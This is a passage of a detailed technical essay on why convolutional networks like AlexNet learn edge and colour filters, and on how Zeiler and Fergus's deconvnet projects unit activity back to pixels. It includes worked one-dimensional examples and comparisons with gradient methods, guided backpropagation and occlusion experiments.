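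*Harmonics of Learning* (Marchetti et al., 2023) proves that, under certain conditions, a network whose output is invariant to a finite group of transformations has weights that recover the Fourier transform on that group. For shifts of an image that wraps around at its borders, these weights are sinusoidal waves. Symmetry therefore gives a reason for stripes that doesn't depend on the content of the images. But this argument also doesn't fully explain AlexNet's filters, because the waves extend across the whole image and AlexNet's output is only roughly invariant to shifts.

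### Kernels and the sensitivity of the output

Another group of theories starts from the parts of the input that matter most to the output. *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines* (2022) introduced the idea for fully connected layers, and Beaglehole, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanism of feature learning in convolutional neural networks*, extended it to kernels. Let W be a matrix with one kernel per row, which in AlexNet's first layer is 96 × 363. Let g be the gradient of the output with respect to one patch, a list of how much the output would change if each of the 363 values in the patch rose slightly. The proposal is that after training

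WᵀW ∝ Σ g gᵀ,

where the sum runs over all patches of all training images. The right-hand side is the average gradient outer product, up to a constant.

Suppose a patch has only two pixels and the output depends only on the second minus the first. Then every g is a multiple of (−1, 1), and the sum is a multiple of the matrix with rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1). If the formula holds, every kernel must be a multiple of (−1, 1), which is the smallest possible edge detector.

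Beaglehole and colleagues tested the formula on networks from the PyTorch software library. The correlation between the two sides was above 0.9 in every layer of AlexNet, and correlations were lower before training. Part of the agreement arises because the right-hand side already contains the kernels. By the chain rule, g = Wᵀd, where d is the gradient with respect to the kernels' responses, so the right-hand side equals Wᵀ(Σ d dᵀ)W. Trained networks approximately satisfy the formula, but it doesn't predict from the photographs which kernels will form.

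Their second experiment avoids this circularity by using a kernel machine instead of a neural network. "Kernel" has an unrelated meaning here and refers to a formula for how similar two images are. The program fits this machine to labeled images, computes the gradient matrix over patches, uses the matrix to reweight the pixels in the similarity formula, and repeats. At the start, the matrix weights all patterns equally. After training on photographs of house numbers, its leading eigenvectors looked like edge detectors, and the matrix also picked out edges in ImageNet photographs. On CIFAR-10 and on traffic signs, many eigenvectors resembled Gabor filters at various angles. Edge detectors can therefore appear without backpropagation through layers. They don't always improve accuracy much, though. It rose from 81.4% to 85.0% on house numbers but only from 67.7% to 68.0% on CIFAR-10.

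The formula does not hold for all networks. In *On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks*, Tansley, Massart and Cartis (2025) allow a power on the right-hand side and prove that, for networks of L layers without rectifiers, the correct power is 1/L under suitable training conditions. For networks with rectifiers, they give a counterexample with two inputs and the output max(0, x₁) + max(0, x₂). In this example WᵀW has equal eigenvalues, but the gradient matrix has eigenvalues of 3/4 and 1/4, which no positive power can make equal. They note that wider networks can compute the same function and satisfy the formula. *The Features at Convergence Theorem* (2025) bases a competing relation on the fact that the gradient of the loss, including the penalty on large weights, must be zero once training has converged.

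Dandi, Vilucchio and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning as Neural Low-Degree Filtering*, go directly from labeled images to filters. They analyze training that starts from very small weights and find that its early steps amplify the leading eigenvectors of

C = average of y x xᵀ,

where x is a patch and y is the centered label of its image. For a classifier that separates animals from vehicles, y is positive for one group and negative for the other. A pattern v then scores highly if (v · x)², its squared strength, differs a lot between animal and vehicle patches. Dandi and colleagues computed C for CIFAR-10 pixels and found a color-sensitive pattern first, followed by localized contrast and edge-like filters. This is the only one of these theories that yields both color and edge filters from a single calculation with no training. The evidence so far comes from small images and a two-way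 task, and ordinary training overtakes the method given enough time and data.

### How much do the labels matter?

Labels appear explicitly in the matrix C but not in Chowers and Weiss's formula. The two approaches are compatible, because the formula assumes only that labels are uncorrelated with a component's strength, while C depends on squared strengths. But they suggest different outcomes for a network trained on random labels, since C would average out to zero, apart from chance variation, and the formula would stay the same.

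Chowers and Weiss trained VGG11 with true labels and with random labels. The two energy profiles had correlations of 0.90 on CIFAR-10, 0.91 on CIFAR-100 and 0.96 on CelebA, a dataset of faces. Hartmut Maennel and colleagues had already studied networks trained with random labels in *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020). According to Chowers and Weiss, Maennel and colleagues explained why the first layers of these networks are useful by showing that the covariance of the kernels and the covariance of the image patches have the same eigenvectors.

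Labels can affect the learned filters if they are designed to. Chowers and Weiss sorted CIFAR-10 images by the strength of one principal component and divided them into ten equal classes. In the case they show, the correlation between the profiles for these labels and for random labels was around zero. Ordinary categories apparently have little influence because few can be recognized from the strength of a single wave in a small patch.

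Transfer experiments provide further evidence that first-layer kernels aren't tailored to particular categories. Yosinski and colleagues randomly divided ImageNet's 1,000 categories into two halves of about 645,000 images each and trained a version of AlexNet on each half. They then copied the first n layers of one network into a new one, froze them, and trained the remaining layers on the other half. When they copied only the first one or two layers, the new network did about as well as one trained entirely on that other half. Accuracy dropped when they copied three or more. However, both halves consist of photographs of objects, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the labels from that of the images.

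Networks can learn these filters from few images. In 2020, Yuki Asano, Christian Rupprecht and Andrea Vedaldi trained AlexNet without labels on many crops and distortions of a single large image. The network's first few layers were about as useful for classification as those of a network trained on millions of labeled photographs, but its deeper layers were clearly worse.

### Does a network need these kernels?

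Chowers and Weiss tested whether networks learn edge and color filters because these are the best way to start classifying an image. They froze the first layer of VGG networks at its random starting values and trained the later layers on CIFAR-10. For deep networks, performance hardly changed. They conclude that the filters can't get their form from being needed, since the later layers compensate for random ones.

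However, Yosinski and colleagues found that randomizing the first layer of AlexNet lowered its accuracy on ImageNet. Also randomizing the second lowered it further, and with three or more random layers accuracy was near chance. They caution that better settings might have helped, since the network with three random layers failed to train.

The size of the kernels may explain the disagreement. A first-layer kernel in VGG covers 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 numbers, and the layer has 64 kernels. Before rectification, 64 random weighted sums of 27 numbers almost certainly retain all the information in the patch, so the next layers can recombine them. AlexNet's 96 kernels each cover 363 numbers, and 96 sums can't retain all the information in those, so the choice of kernels determines what is kept. Chowers and Weiss's conclusion is therefore convincing for small kernels but doesn't apply to AlexNet, where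 the learned kernels seem better than random ones.

Fixed Gabor filters work reasonably well in place of learned first-stage filters. In a 2020 paper, Joel Dapello, Tiago Marques and colleagues replaced the first stage of several networks, including AlexNet, with a bank of Gabor filters based on measurements of monkey cortex. After the filters, they added simple models of the cortex's nonlinear responses, then random noise. The networks lost some accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs but were more accurate on corrupted images and on images altered to fool them. The noise and nonlinear responses also contributed to this improvement.

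### Do different networks learn the same kernels?

Separately trained networks learn filters with nearly the same mix of frequencies. Chowers and Weiss report correlations of 0.97 to 0.99 between the energy profiles of VGG11 networks with different random starting weights, and 0.80 to 0.92 between VGG11 and ResNet18. Individual kernels don't always match. In *Convergent Learning* (2015), Yixuan Li, Jason Yosinski and colleagues tried to pair the units of separately trained AlexNet-type networks one to one. Some units had close counterparts and others had none. In some cases, a group of units in one network covered the same range of patterns as a group in another but divided it up differently.

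In *The Master Key Filters Hypothesis*, a 2025 conference paper, Babaiee, Kiassari and colleagues make a stronger claim about depthwise separable networks, a newer design in which each kernel slides over a single feature map and a separate step mixes the maps. Such a kernel has only one slice, so one can print it as a gray tile at any depth. They propose that these kernels converge to the same general set whatever the dataset, task or architecture. They repeated an experiment by Yosinski and colleagues that transfers layers from a network trained on man-made objects to one trained on natural ones. In ConvNeXt Tiny, they could transfer and freeze every depthwise kernel without lowering the original accuracy of 86.9%. Shuffling the kernels across layers reduced accuracy only to 86.2%. However, the network was free to relearn how to mix the maps, and that step may hold most of what is specific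 to a task.

*The Quest for Universal Master Key Filters in DS-CNNs* (Babaiee, Kiassari and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up, narrows the set to eight. The researchers generated 50 typical 7 × 7 kernels from those of trained networks. They replaced each trained kernel with the closest match of the form a·f + b, where f is one of the 50, and removed candidates one by one as long as accuracy stayed high. The eight that remained resemble Gaussians, differences of Gaussians and first derivatives of Gaussians. Using them to replace all 49,632 kernels of the largest network, without retraining, lowered ImageNet accuracy from 86.3% to 82.8%. Eight random kernels gave about 0.1%, the accuracy expected from guessing among 1,000 categories.

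Although the summary mentions eight filters, each replaced kernel keeps its own a and b, so the network still has nearly 100,000 adjustable numbers. Some of the resemblances are also looser than they look. A true Gaussian's weights add up to one, but *Modelling and analysis of the 8 filters* (2025) points out that the two filters that look like a Gaussian or a sharpened dot have weights that add up to zero because of a normalization step in the search.

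The eight kernels only partly resemble AlexNet's filters. The first derivative of a Gaussian is an edge detector very similar to a Gabor function with a phase of −90°. But none of the eight has several parallel stripes, and a kernel with one slice can't contrast colors. Small, smooth contrast detectors recur across these designs, but their details depend on the size of the kernels and their input.

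### The resemblance to visual cortex

In the late 1950s, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel began recording from cells in the visual cortex of cats and found many that respond to a bar or edge at a particular angle. The ones they called simple cells have elongated, side-by-side regions where light either raises or lowers the response, like the bright and dark stripes of a printed kernel. John Daugman proposed the two-dimensional Gabor function as a model of these cells. A filter's spread in position, Δx, and its spread in frequency, Δf, can't both be small, because their product is at least 1/(4π). In 1985, Daugman showed that a Gabor function with a complex wave in place of the cosine reaches this limit in both dimensions.

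Like simple cells in the visual cortex, AlexNet's striped kernels are selective for orientation, frequency and phase within a small area. No single first-layer kernel can act like a complex cell, which responds to a suitably oriented bar almost anywhere in its receptive field. The match with simple cells is also imperfect. Dario Ringach's recordings from monkeys, published in 2002, include many cells with compact, blob-like fields that sparse coding and independent component analysis seldom produced at the time.

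The parallel with biological vision is weaker for color. *An account of the genesis of the parvo- and magnocellular division* (Vogelsang, Vogelsang and colleagues, 2024) describes two groups of cells in the early visual pathway of mammals. Parvocellular cells are sensitive to both fine detail and color, while magnocellular cells are insensitive to both. AlexNet's kernels instead tend to show fine stripes in gray and coarse patterns in color. They more closely resemble the division within the parvocellular group, where some cells prefer fine, oriented detail and others prefer coarser, less oriented patterns.

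Vogelsang and colleagues suspected that the order of visual experience causes the biological division, since newborns see blurrily and with little color. They modified AlexNet to have 48 first-layer kernels of 22 × 22 pixels. They trained one network on normal photographs for 200 passes through the dataset, and another on blurred gray photographs for the first 100 passes and normal ones for the rest. Only the second network developed a cluster of kernels with both low frequency and little color, and the cluster remained after the 100 passes of normal photographs.

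The change also affected classification. On images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, the normally trained network chose the shape category in 22.4% of cases and the texture category in 23.4%. The other network chose shape in 31.1% and texture in 10.0%. When the researchers silenced its 10 least colorful kernels, these rates fell to 7.8% and 4.3%. Silencing the kernels mainly made the network worse at recognizing both shapes and textures. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, the proportion matching the shape fell only from 76% to 64%, compared with 49% in the normally trained network. The paper concludes that the preference for shape had almost disappeared, but that is true only of the gap in percentage points.

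## How does a deconvnet project a feature back to pixels?

The deconvnet traces one strong response back to the pixels using the trained network's own kernels. It involves no learning, although deconvnets were originally a learning method.

### A network that builds images from features

In 2010, Zeiler, Krishnan and colleagues, in *Deconvolutional Networks*, extended Olshausen and Field's sparse coding from small patches to whole images. A learned pattern can then occur at any position, so its coefficients form a feature map instead of a single number. A year later, Zeiler, Taylor and Fergus (2011), in *Adaptive Deconvolutional Networks for Mid and High Level Feature Learning*, stacked several such layers and put max pooling between them. Their network doesn't compute its feature maps by sliding kernels over the image. For each layer, it searches for the maps z₁, z₂, … that minimize

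C = (λ/2) ‖ŷ − y‖² + Σₖ |zₖ|,

where y is the image, ŷ is the image rebuilt from the maps, and |zₖ| is the sum of the absolute values in map k. The constant λ sets how much accuracy counts against sparsity. No labels enter the formula.

Even for the fourth layer, ŷ consists of pixels. Earlier layered models trained each layer to reproduce only the output of the layer below, and Zeiler and colleagues argue that the upper layers of such models gradually lose touch with the photograph. But the way from a high layer to the pixels leads back through the pooling steps, and max pooling doesn't keep the position of the value it selects. They therefore recorded that position for every pooling region, in variables called switches. Unpooling puts each value back where its switch points and fills the other places with zeros. If F stands for convolution with a layer's filters and U for unpooling, the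 reconstruction from the third layer is

ŷ = F₁ U₁ F₂ U₂ F₃ z₃.

With the switches fixed, every step in this chain is linear, so projecting each activation to pixels separately produces images that add up to the full reconstruction. For each feature map in their network, Zeiler and colleagues took the largest activation in 3,060 training photographs and projected it alone. The first layer contained oriented Gabor-like patterns, the second contained junctions and curves, and the fourth contained fairly complete objects.

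### From learning method to probe

In his doctoral thesis, *Hierarchical Convolutional Deep Learning in Computer Vision*, Zeiler (2014) explains why he gave up on deconvolutional networks as classifiers. Without labels, they had trouble matching the best classification methods. He tried adding a classification term to the training objective, but balancing it against the other two terms made the network unstable. Repeatedly searching for feature maps was also too slow for millions of images, and storing the maps and switches between rounds took too much memory. The AlexNet results came out at about the same time.

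The move from deconvolutional to convolutional networks was easy because, as Zeiler puts it, the forward pass of one is the backward pass of the other. The old code could also be reused for visualization. In *Stochastic Pooling for Regularization of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2013), published ten months before their visualization paper, Zeiler and Fergus used a deconvolutional network to project the third-layer feature maps of a small trained convolutional network back to pixels. The visualization paper made this its main method, using the deconvnet "just as a probe" of a network trained on ImageNet.

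### The algorithm

The first step is an ordinary forward pass. In layer l, with kernels Kₗ and biases bₗ, the network computes

zₗ = Kₗ pₗ₋₁ + bₗ,
aₗ = max(0, zₗ),
(pₗ, sₗ) = pool(aₗ).

Here p₀ is the photograph, pₗ is the pooled output of layer l, and sₗ is the set of switches. Writing the convolution as a product with Kₗ is legitimate because it is a weighted sum at every position. The program then chooses one activation, keeps its value and sets every other activation in that layer to zero. A hat marks the values on the way down. For each layer, the deconvnet carries out three steps:

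unpool: ûₗ = U(sₗ) p̂ₗ,
rectify: r̂ₗ = max(0, ûₗ),
filter: p̂ₗ₋₁ = Kₗᵀ r̂ₗ.

The output of the last step is the input to the next layer down, and p̂₀ is the final image. Layers without pooling skip the first step. The projection does not use the biases.

Kₗᵀ, the transpose of the convolution, multiplies the value at each position by every weight of the kernel and adds the products to the patch that the kernel covered in the forward pass. A value of 2, for example, adds a copy of the kernel at twice its strength to the layer below, and where copies overlap, their values are summed. Zeiler and Fergus describe the same operation as flipping the kernel horizontally and vertically and sliding it over the map. First-layer kernels are in color, so the copies added to the image are also in color.

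### An example in one dimension

Take an image with a single row of five pixels, (0, 0, 3, 1, 2), and a first-layer kernel (−1, 1) without bias. The kernel detects steps from dark to bright. Its responses are

z = (0, 3, −2, 1).

The 3 is the large step from the second pixel to the third, the −2 is the drop after it, and the 1 is the small step at the end. Rectifying gives (0, 3, 0, 1). Pooling in pairs leaves (3, 1), and the switches record that the first value came from position 2 and the second from position 4. A second-layer unit with weights (1, −1) then has the value 3 − 1 = 2. This unit's value rises with a step in the left half and falls with a step in the right half.

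The deconvnet starts from this 2. Rectifying leaves it unchanged, and the transposed weights turn it into (2, −2), one value for each pooled response. The remaining steps are

unpool: (0, 2, 0, −2),
rectify: (0, 2, 0, 0),
filter: (0, −2, 2, 0, 0).

The last line is the projected picture, which shows a dark pixel next to a bright one where the large step is in the image, if zero is displayed as mid-gray. Pixels can be negative because the deconvnet doesn't rectify after the final filtering.

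The signal for the same unit's gradient descends in almost the same way, except that the rectifier blocks only the positions where the forward response was zero or negative. Positions 2 and 4 both had positive responses, so the −2 gets through:

unpool: (0, 2, 0, −2),
apply the forward mask: (0, 2, 0, −2),
filter: (0, −2, 2, 2, −2).

This is the gradient, (0, −1, 1, 1, −1), times the unit's value of 2. It contains a second edge at the image's small step, with the opposite sign, bright on the left and dark on the right.

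The deconvnet has dropped the edge that inhibits the unit, so its picture suggests that the unit ignores the right half of the image. In fact, that edge affects the response as much per unit of brightness as the other one. If the last pixel rises from 2 to 3, the unit's value falls from 2 to 1. The deconvnet would then draw the same left edge at half the strength, without showing why it was fainter. Multiplying the gradient by the image pixel by pixel and adding the products gives 3 + 1 − 2 = 2, the unit's actual value. The same calculation with the deconvnet's picture, divided by 2 for comparison, gives 3.

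The example also shows that transposing a convolution doesn't invert it. Zeiler and Fergus wrote in the November 2013 version of their paper that the flipped kernels invert the filtering, and in the 2014 version that they do so approximately. An exact inverse would have to find pixels that give (0, 2, 0, 0) when filtered with the kernel (−1, 1). One solution is the row (0, 0, 2, 2, 2), a step with a bright surface behind it. The deconvnet instead places the kernel at the position of the step and leaves everything beyond it gray. A deconvnet should therefore produce outlines rather than filled shapes for kernels whose weights sum to zero, as in most edge detectors.

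### What the switches contribute

Suppose the large step had come one pixel earlier, in the image (0, 3, 3, 1, 2). The pooled responses would still be (3, 1), and the second-layer unit would still have the value 2. Only the first switch would differ, pointing to position 1, and the deconvnet would produce (−2, 2, 0, 0, 0). The same unit with the same value thus gives two different pictures, solely because of the switches. Without switches, spreading each value evenly over its pooling region would give (−1, 0, 1, 0, 0) for both images, a blurred edge between the two positions.

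The 2011 paper tests such substitutes on photographs. Spreading the values evenly, as Lee and colleagues had done in their deep belief network, blurred the reconstructions. Placing each value at the center of its region made the edges jitter. Both substitutes made recognition from the reconstructed images worse. The 2011 network also pooled across neighboring feature maps, so a switch recorded which map had the maximum as well as where it was. Losing the choice of map caused the worst errors, distorting whole objects. This problem doesn't arise in the later deconvnet, because AlexNet and its relatives pool within each map separately.

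*Stochastic Pooling for Regularization of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* tests how the choice of pooling locations affects the projection. Stochastic pooling picks a value from each region at random, with larger values more likely to be picked. Zeiler and Fergus projected the third layer's activity for a picture of a horse, using locations drawn this way. The results looked much like those from max pooling, with small local distortions. They then changed only the probabilities, making every location in a region equally likely, and almost all of the horse's structure disappeared, especially when they did this in the lower layers.

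Much of the resemblance between these projections and the photograph comes from the recorded positions, called switches, and less from the activation at the top. In the Zeiler-Fergus network, the first pooling layer alone produces 55 × 55 × 96 = 290,400 switches for each photograph, nearly twice as many as there are numbers in the photograph. Only the switches inside the chosen unit's receptive field affect its picture, but they fix the position of every edge that the deconvnet draws there.

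Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014) found the same dependence in *Striving for Simplicity*. They trained an ImageNet classifier that shrank its maps using kernels with a stride of 2 or more instead of pooling layers. Such a network has no switches to record, so a deconvnet can run on it without a photograph. For the first three layers, this gave one clear pattern per unit. (Oddly, the first layer had not learned the usual Gabor-like filters, which appeared only in the third.) For higher layers, the pictures had no sharp or recognizable structure. Springenberg and colleagues explain that a unit in a high layer responds to many different arrangements of its parts, so no single pattern can represent it, and a particular image is needed to determine which arrangement to draw.

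### The deconvnet and the gradient

*Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, by Karen Simonyan, Andrea Vedaldi and Andrew Zisserman, compares the deconvnet with the gradient calculation for each type of layer. At a convolutional layer, both apply the flipped kernel, so they match exactly. At a max pooling layer, both send the signal only to the position of the maximum, which the deconvnet has recorded in a switch. They differ at the rectifier, where the gradient calculation passes a signal if the forward input at that position was positive, while the deconvnet passes it if the signal itself is positive.

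*Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* introduces its own method, the saliency map, which starts from the score of a whole category, such as "dog", in the last layer. The method computes the gradient of that score with respect to the pixels, takes absolute values, and keeps the largest of the three color values at each pixel. The brightest pixels in the map are those where a small change would affect the score most. For the five-pixel example, the map would be (0, 1, 1, 1, 1). It includes both edges but doesn't show which one excites the unit, because it discards signs. The paper calls gradient methods a generalization of the deconvnet because they apply to fully connected layers as well as convolutional ones.

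The 2014 version by Zeiler and Fergus acknowledges the similarity and lists a second difference. AlexNet and the Zeiler-Fergus network contain contrast normalization, which scales each response down when other feature maps are active at the same position. A true gradient would account for this, since raising one response lowers its neighbors, but the deconvnet skips the normalization. The deconvnet and the gradient therefore match in all layers but the rectifier only if the network has no normalization.

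Springenberg and colleagues combined the two rectifier rules into a third, guided backpropagation, which passes a signal only where both the signal and the forward input are positive. In the table, z is the rectifier's input in the forward pass and R is the signal from the layer above. The last column applies each rule to four positions with z = (3, 1, −2, −1) and R = (2, −2, 2, −2).

| Method | Signal passed down | Condition for passing | Result |
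|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient (*Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*) | R · 1[z > 0] | The forward input was positive | (2, −2, 0, 0) |
| Deconvnet (Zeiler and Fergus) | R · 1[R > 0] = max(0, R) | The signal is positive | (2, 0, 2, 0) |
| Guided backpropagation (Springenberg and colleagues) | R · 1[z > 0] · 1[R > 0] | Both are positive | (2, 0, 0, 0) |

Each rule is thus defined by whether it applies the forward mask and whether it rectifies the signal. *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (2018) uses these two choices to give the three methods a common definition. The linear deconvolutional network of 2011 neither masked nor rectified, so it let every signal through.

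The second position in the table is the inhibiting edge from the worked example, which both the deconvnet and guided backpropagation remove. As *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017) points out, both methods can therefore miss inputs that lower the output. The third position shows a different kind of error, which only the deconvnet makes. For example, with the same five pixels and no pooling, a unit that adds the second and third rectified responses has the value 3 + 0 = 3. Its deconvnet picture is (0, −3, 0, 3, 0), whereas the gradient times the value is (0, −3, 3, 0, 0). The deconvnet picture has a step from dark to bright between the third and fourth pixels, where the image actually gets darker. This false step also cancels the bright side of the real one.

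Pooling mostly prevents the deconvnet from sending a signal through a unit that was inactive in the forward pass. A switch points to the largest response in its region, which is positive unless the whole region is inactive, so the switches block much of what the forward mask would block. The Zeiler-Fergus network pools only after its first, second and fifth convolutional layers, so nothing stops the deconvnet from sending a signal through inactive units in the third and fourth.

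This also helps explain the results without pooling. Guided backpropagation gave sharp pictures from the upper layers of Springenberg and colleagues' network, where the deconvnet had failed. They suggest that the pattern of active and inactive rectifiers replaces the missing switches. To compare the methods more fairly, they replaced the trained network's strides with 2 × 2 max pooling, which gave the deconvnet its switches. Guided backpropagation's pictures still looked better. Since the network had not been trained with pooling, they repeated the comparison on the Caffe library's copy of AlexNet, which had been, and again found guided backpropagation's pictures cleaner, judging by eye as they had throughout.

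In 2016, Mahendran and Vedaldi arrived at the same combined rule and called it DeSaliNet. They write that gradient pictures are well localized but lack structure, while deconvnet pictures outline objects accurately but are less concentrated on the relevant place.

### Why rectify on the way down?

Zeiler and Fergus justify the rectifier on the grounds that feature maps in the trained network are never negative, so a valid reconstruction of one shouldn't be negative either. This is reasonable if the values passed down through the deconvnet are estimates of activity. In the worked example, the deconvnet replaced a −2 with zero at a position where the actual activity was +1. Zero is closer to the actual activity, but the replacement loses the fact that activity at this position counts against the unit. The deconvnet therefore rectifies as if it were reconstructing activity, although people usually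 read its pictures as showing what drives the unit.

In a footnote to the 2014 version, they report that they also tried the forward mask in place of the rectifier, and that the pictures were "significantly less clear". Apart from contrast normalization, this alternative is the gradient times the activation. So they had tried something very close to the gradient and preferred the deconvnet because its pictures were clearer. That is a sensible way to choose a tool for browsing through hundreds of units, but a clear picture can still leave out something that matters, such as the missing edge.

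*Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (2015) suggests that the difference in clarity arises because the forward mask switches abruptly between passing and blocking a signal, while the rectifier changes continuously with the signal. The paper argues that this continuity helps the deconvnet capture larger structures, which can be useful for showing evidence of a whole object. It also notes that nothing rescales the signal from layer to layer, so a few large values can dominate the final picture.

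### Limits that Zeiler and Fergus state

The deconvnet shows one activation at a time, which Zeiler and Fergus call a general shortcoming. A layer's joint activity may mean something that no single activation does, and because of the rectifier, adding up the separate projections doesn't recover it. In the worked example, if a second unit has weights (0, 1), its value is 1. Projected alone, it gives (0, 0, 0, −1, 1), the small step on the right. When both units are projected together, their signals for the right half add up to −2 + 1 = −1, the rectifier sets this sum to zero, and the small step doesn't appear. In the linear network of 2011, the separate projections did add up to the joint projection.

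A projection also depends on the photograph that produced it. Zeiler and Fergus describe it as resembling a small piece of the original image, with each structure weighted by its contribution to the activation. They add that the projections implicitly show which parts of the image help distinguish categories, because the network learned to distinguish them. However, the projections show at most the parts that increase a unit's activation, and an edge that inhibits the unit also helps distinguish categories. To show how much a unit's preferred stimulus varies, they projected its nine strongest activations from different images and printed the projections side by side.

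Finally, the projections are not samples from the model. A generative model assigns probabilities to images and can produce new ones that are typical under those probabilities. Neither the trained classifier nor the deconvnet can do this. The deconvnet also doesn't search for the image that excites the unit most, as activation maximization does. Feeding the picture (0, −2, 2, 0, 0) back into the example network gives the unit a value of 4, twice its response to the original image, because the inhibiting step is gone and the remaining one is steeper. But the deconvnet procedure doesn't include this check, and it doesn't guarantee how strongly the unit would respond to its output.

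## What did Zeiler and Fergus see in the deeper layers?

Zeiler and Fergus ran the ImageNet validation photographs through their modified AlexNet and picked a random subset of units from layers 2 to 5. For each unit, they showed the projections of its nine strongest activations next to the photograph patches that had caused them. The random choice kept them from presenting only the best-looking units. But they don't report what proportion of the units is easy to interpret, and they discuss only a handful in the text.

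### From corners to keyboards

Units in layer 2 respond to corners and to combinations of edges and colors. In layer 3, one unit's nine patches contain mesh patterns and another's contain text. Units in layer 4 are more specific to categories, and one responds to dog faces and another to birds' legs. In layer 5, the patches show whole objects, such as keyboards and dogs, in varied poses.

Part of this progression follows from the architecture. By the same arithmetic as for AlexNet, a layer-2 unit in the Zeiler-Fergus network covers 27 × 27 pixels, so it can hardly respond to a whole keyboard. The table gives each layer's receptive field. Its last column comes from a separate test, in which Zeiler and Fergus kept the trained network up to a given layer and trained a linear classifier on that layer's output. The classifier sorted photographs into the categories of Caltech-256, another image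 collection, after training on 60 examples of each.

| Layer | Receptive field (pixels per side) | Examples | Accuracy on Caltech-256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | edges, colors | 24.6% |
| 2 | 27 | corners, edges combined with color | 39.6% |
| 3 | 75 | mesh, text | 46.0% |
| 4 | 107 | dog faces, birds' legs | 51.3% |
| 5 | 139 | keyboards, dogs, grass | 65.6% |

Accuracy rises at every step and reaches 71.7% at layer 7. (On the smaller Caltech-101, it levels off after layer 5 at about 86%.) Deeper layers therefore make categories easier to separate, as the pictures suggest. But the classifier can combine all the units in a layer, so its accuracy doesn't show that any single unit represents a category.

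The grass in the last row belongs to a layer-5 unit whose nine patches seem to have little in common. The projections show the grass in the background and leave out the foreground objects. Someone who saw only the patches might have failed to work out what the unit responds to, or named it after an object that appeared in two of them.

### Patches without projections

In the same month, *Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation* (Girshick, Donahue and colleagues, 2013) presented a method that uses only patches. The team fine-tuned a copy of AlexNet to detect objects, then ranked about 10 million held-out image regions by how strongly they activated each unit. They dropped regions that overlapped a higher-ranked one and printed the top 16. Their main figure shows six of the 256 units in the pooled fifth layer, which they chose as a representative sample.

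Some of these units match a recognizable concept, such as people or text. Others respond to red blobs, shiny reflections, or triangular structures with windows. One responds to both dog faces and arrays of dots, presumably because two eyes and a nose also look like dark dots. Girshick and colleagues conclude that the layer combines a few units tuned to categories with many that jointly represent "shape, texture, color, and material properties".

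They call their method complementary to the deconvnet. A projection can narrow down which part of a crop excited the unit, but it is only as reliable as the deconvnet. The paper reports no separate test of the grass unit, such as covering the grass.

Both methods examine one unit at a time. *Visualizing and Comparing AlexNet and VGG using Deconvolutional Layers* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2016) instead arranges patches on a plane so that patches with similar responses across a whole layer lie close together. In a middle layer of VGG-16, neighboring patches shared a texture or a simple shape, such as fur, water or slanted lines. In the last convolutional layer, neighboring patches showed the same kind of thing, such as cars, insects or dog faces. The units most active for the car patches responded to windows, wheels and other car parts. This progression agrees with the one Zeiler and Fergus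 found, although the evidence comes from a deeper network and a few selected regions of the plane.

### How the features develop during training

To see when the features appear, Zeiler and Fergus saved the network after 1, 2, 5, 10, 20, 30, 40 and 64 epochs, or passes through the training set. At each stage, they found the training image that activated a given unit most strongly and projected that activation back to pixels. The lower layers settled within a few epochs, but the upper layers took 40 to 50 of the 70 epochs in the 12-day training run. They concluded that such networks need to train until they fully converge.

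The pictures sometimes change abruptly from one stage of training to the next because a different photograph now excites the unit most. Such a jump can exaggerate how much the unit has changed, since a tiny change in the weights can swap two photographs that excite it almost equally. It is still plausible that the upper layers develop slowly, because their input keeps changing until the layers below have settled.

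### Moving, scaling and rotating the image

The November 2013 version of the paper also measures how the network responds to changes in an image, an experiment the 2014 version leaves out. Zeiler and Fergus shifted five images vertically, rescaled them and rotated them by varying amounts. For each change, they computed the Euclidean distance between the original and altered images' activations in layers 1 and 7, and recorded the probability of the correct label.

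Small changes to the image had a dramatic effect in layer 1, as with the Gabor kernel, whose response disappeared when the grating moved by three pixels. The effect was smaller in layer 7, where it grew roughly in proportion to the amount of shift or scaling. The predicted label was stable under shifts and scaling but generally not under rotation, except for objects with rotational symmetry, such as the entertainment center in the paper's example.

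Architecture probably explains only part of this. Pooling absorbs small shifts, but the network was also trained on shifted and mirrored crops of each photograph, and the paper mentions no rotated ones. The experiment can't separate the effect of the architecture from that of the training data, and five images are too few to show how stable the network is in general.

### Covering parts of the image

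A classifier could label a photograph correctly from the object's surroundings, for example by predicting "boat" whenever there is water. Zeiler and Fergus tested whether their network relied on the object itself by covering part of a photograph with a gray square and running the result through the network. They recorded the probability of the correct label, the most probable label, and the total activity in the layer-5 feature map that had responded most strongly to the uncovered photograph. They repeated this for every position of the square and displayed the results as colored maps.

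They show three photographs:

- **A Pomeranian with a tennis ball.** The strongest feature map responds to the dog's face. Covering the face lowers both the map's activity and the probability of "Pomeranian". If the square covers the face but not the ball, the most probable label becomes "tennis ball".
- **A car, labeled "car wheel".** The strongest map responds to text on the car, but the label depends most on the wheel. Other labels that come out on top for some positions are "racer", "cab" and "police van".
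- **An Afghan hound in a scene with several objects.** The strongest map picks out faces, while the label depends on the dog. Covering parts of the scene also produces labels such as "mortarboard", "academic gown" and "ice lolly".

In all three images, the probability drops when the square covers the labeled object, so the network isn't relying on the background alone. The car and the Afghan hound show that the most active feature map isn't always the one that decides the label. In the car image, the strongest layer-5 feature map responds to the text, so using it to explain the "car wheel" label would be misleading.

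Three photographs can't show how often a network depends on context, but other work has found examples of it. When Yu and colleagues projected the last layer of VGG-16 for a photograph of a mousetrap, the projection retained the head of a mouse, which they attribute to mice and mousetraps often appearing together. In the four photographs they used to compare AlexNet with VGG-16, AlexNet kept more unrelated background in its last convolutional layer, and they think this often disturbs its prediction.

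Zeiler and Fergus also regard the experiment as validating their other pictures, because activity in the chosen map fell when the square covered the region that appears in the map's projection. The drop confirms that the projection shows the right location. It is weaker evidence that the structure drawn there is what excites the unit, because the square hides everything else in that region too.

### Do the features match parts across images?

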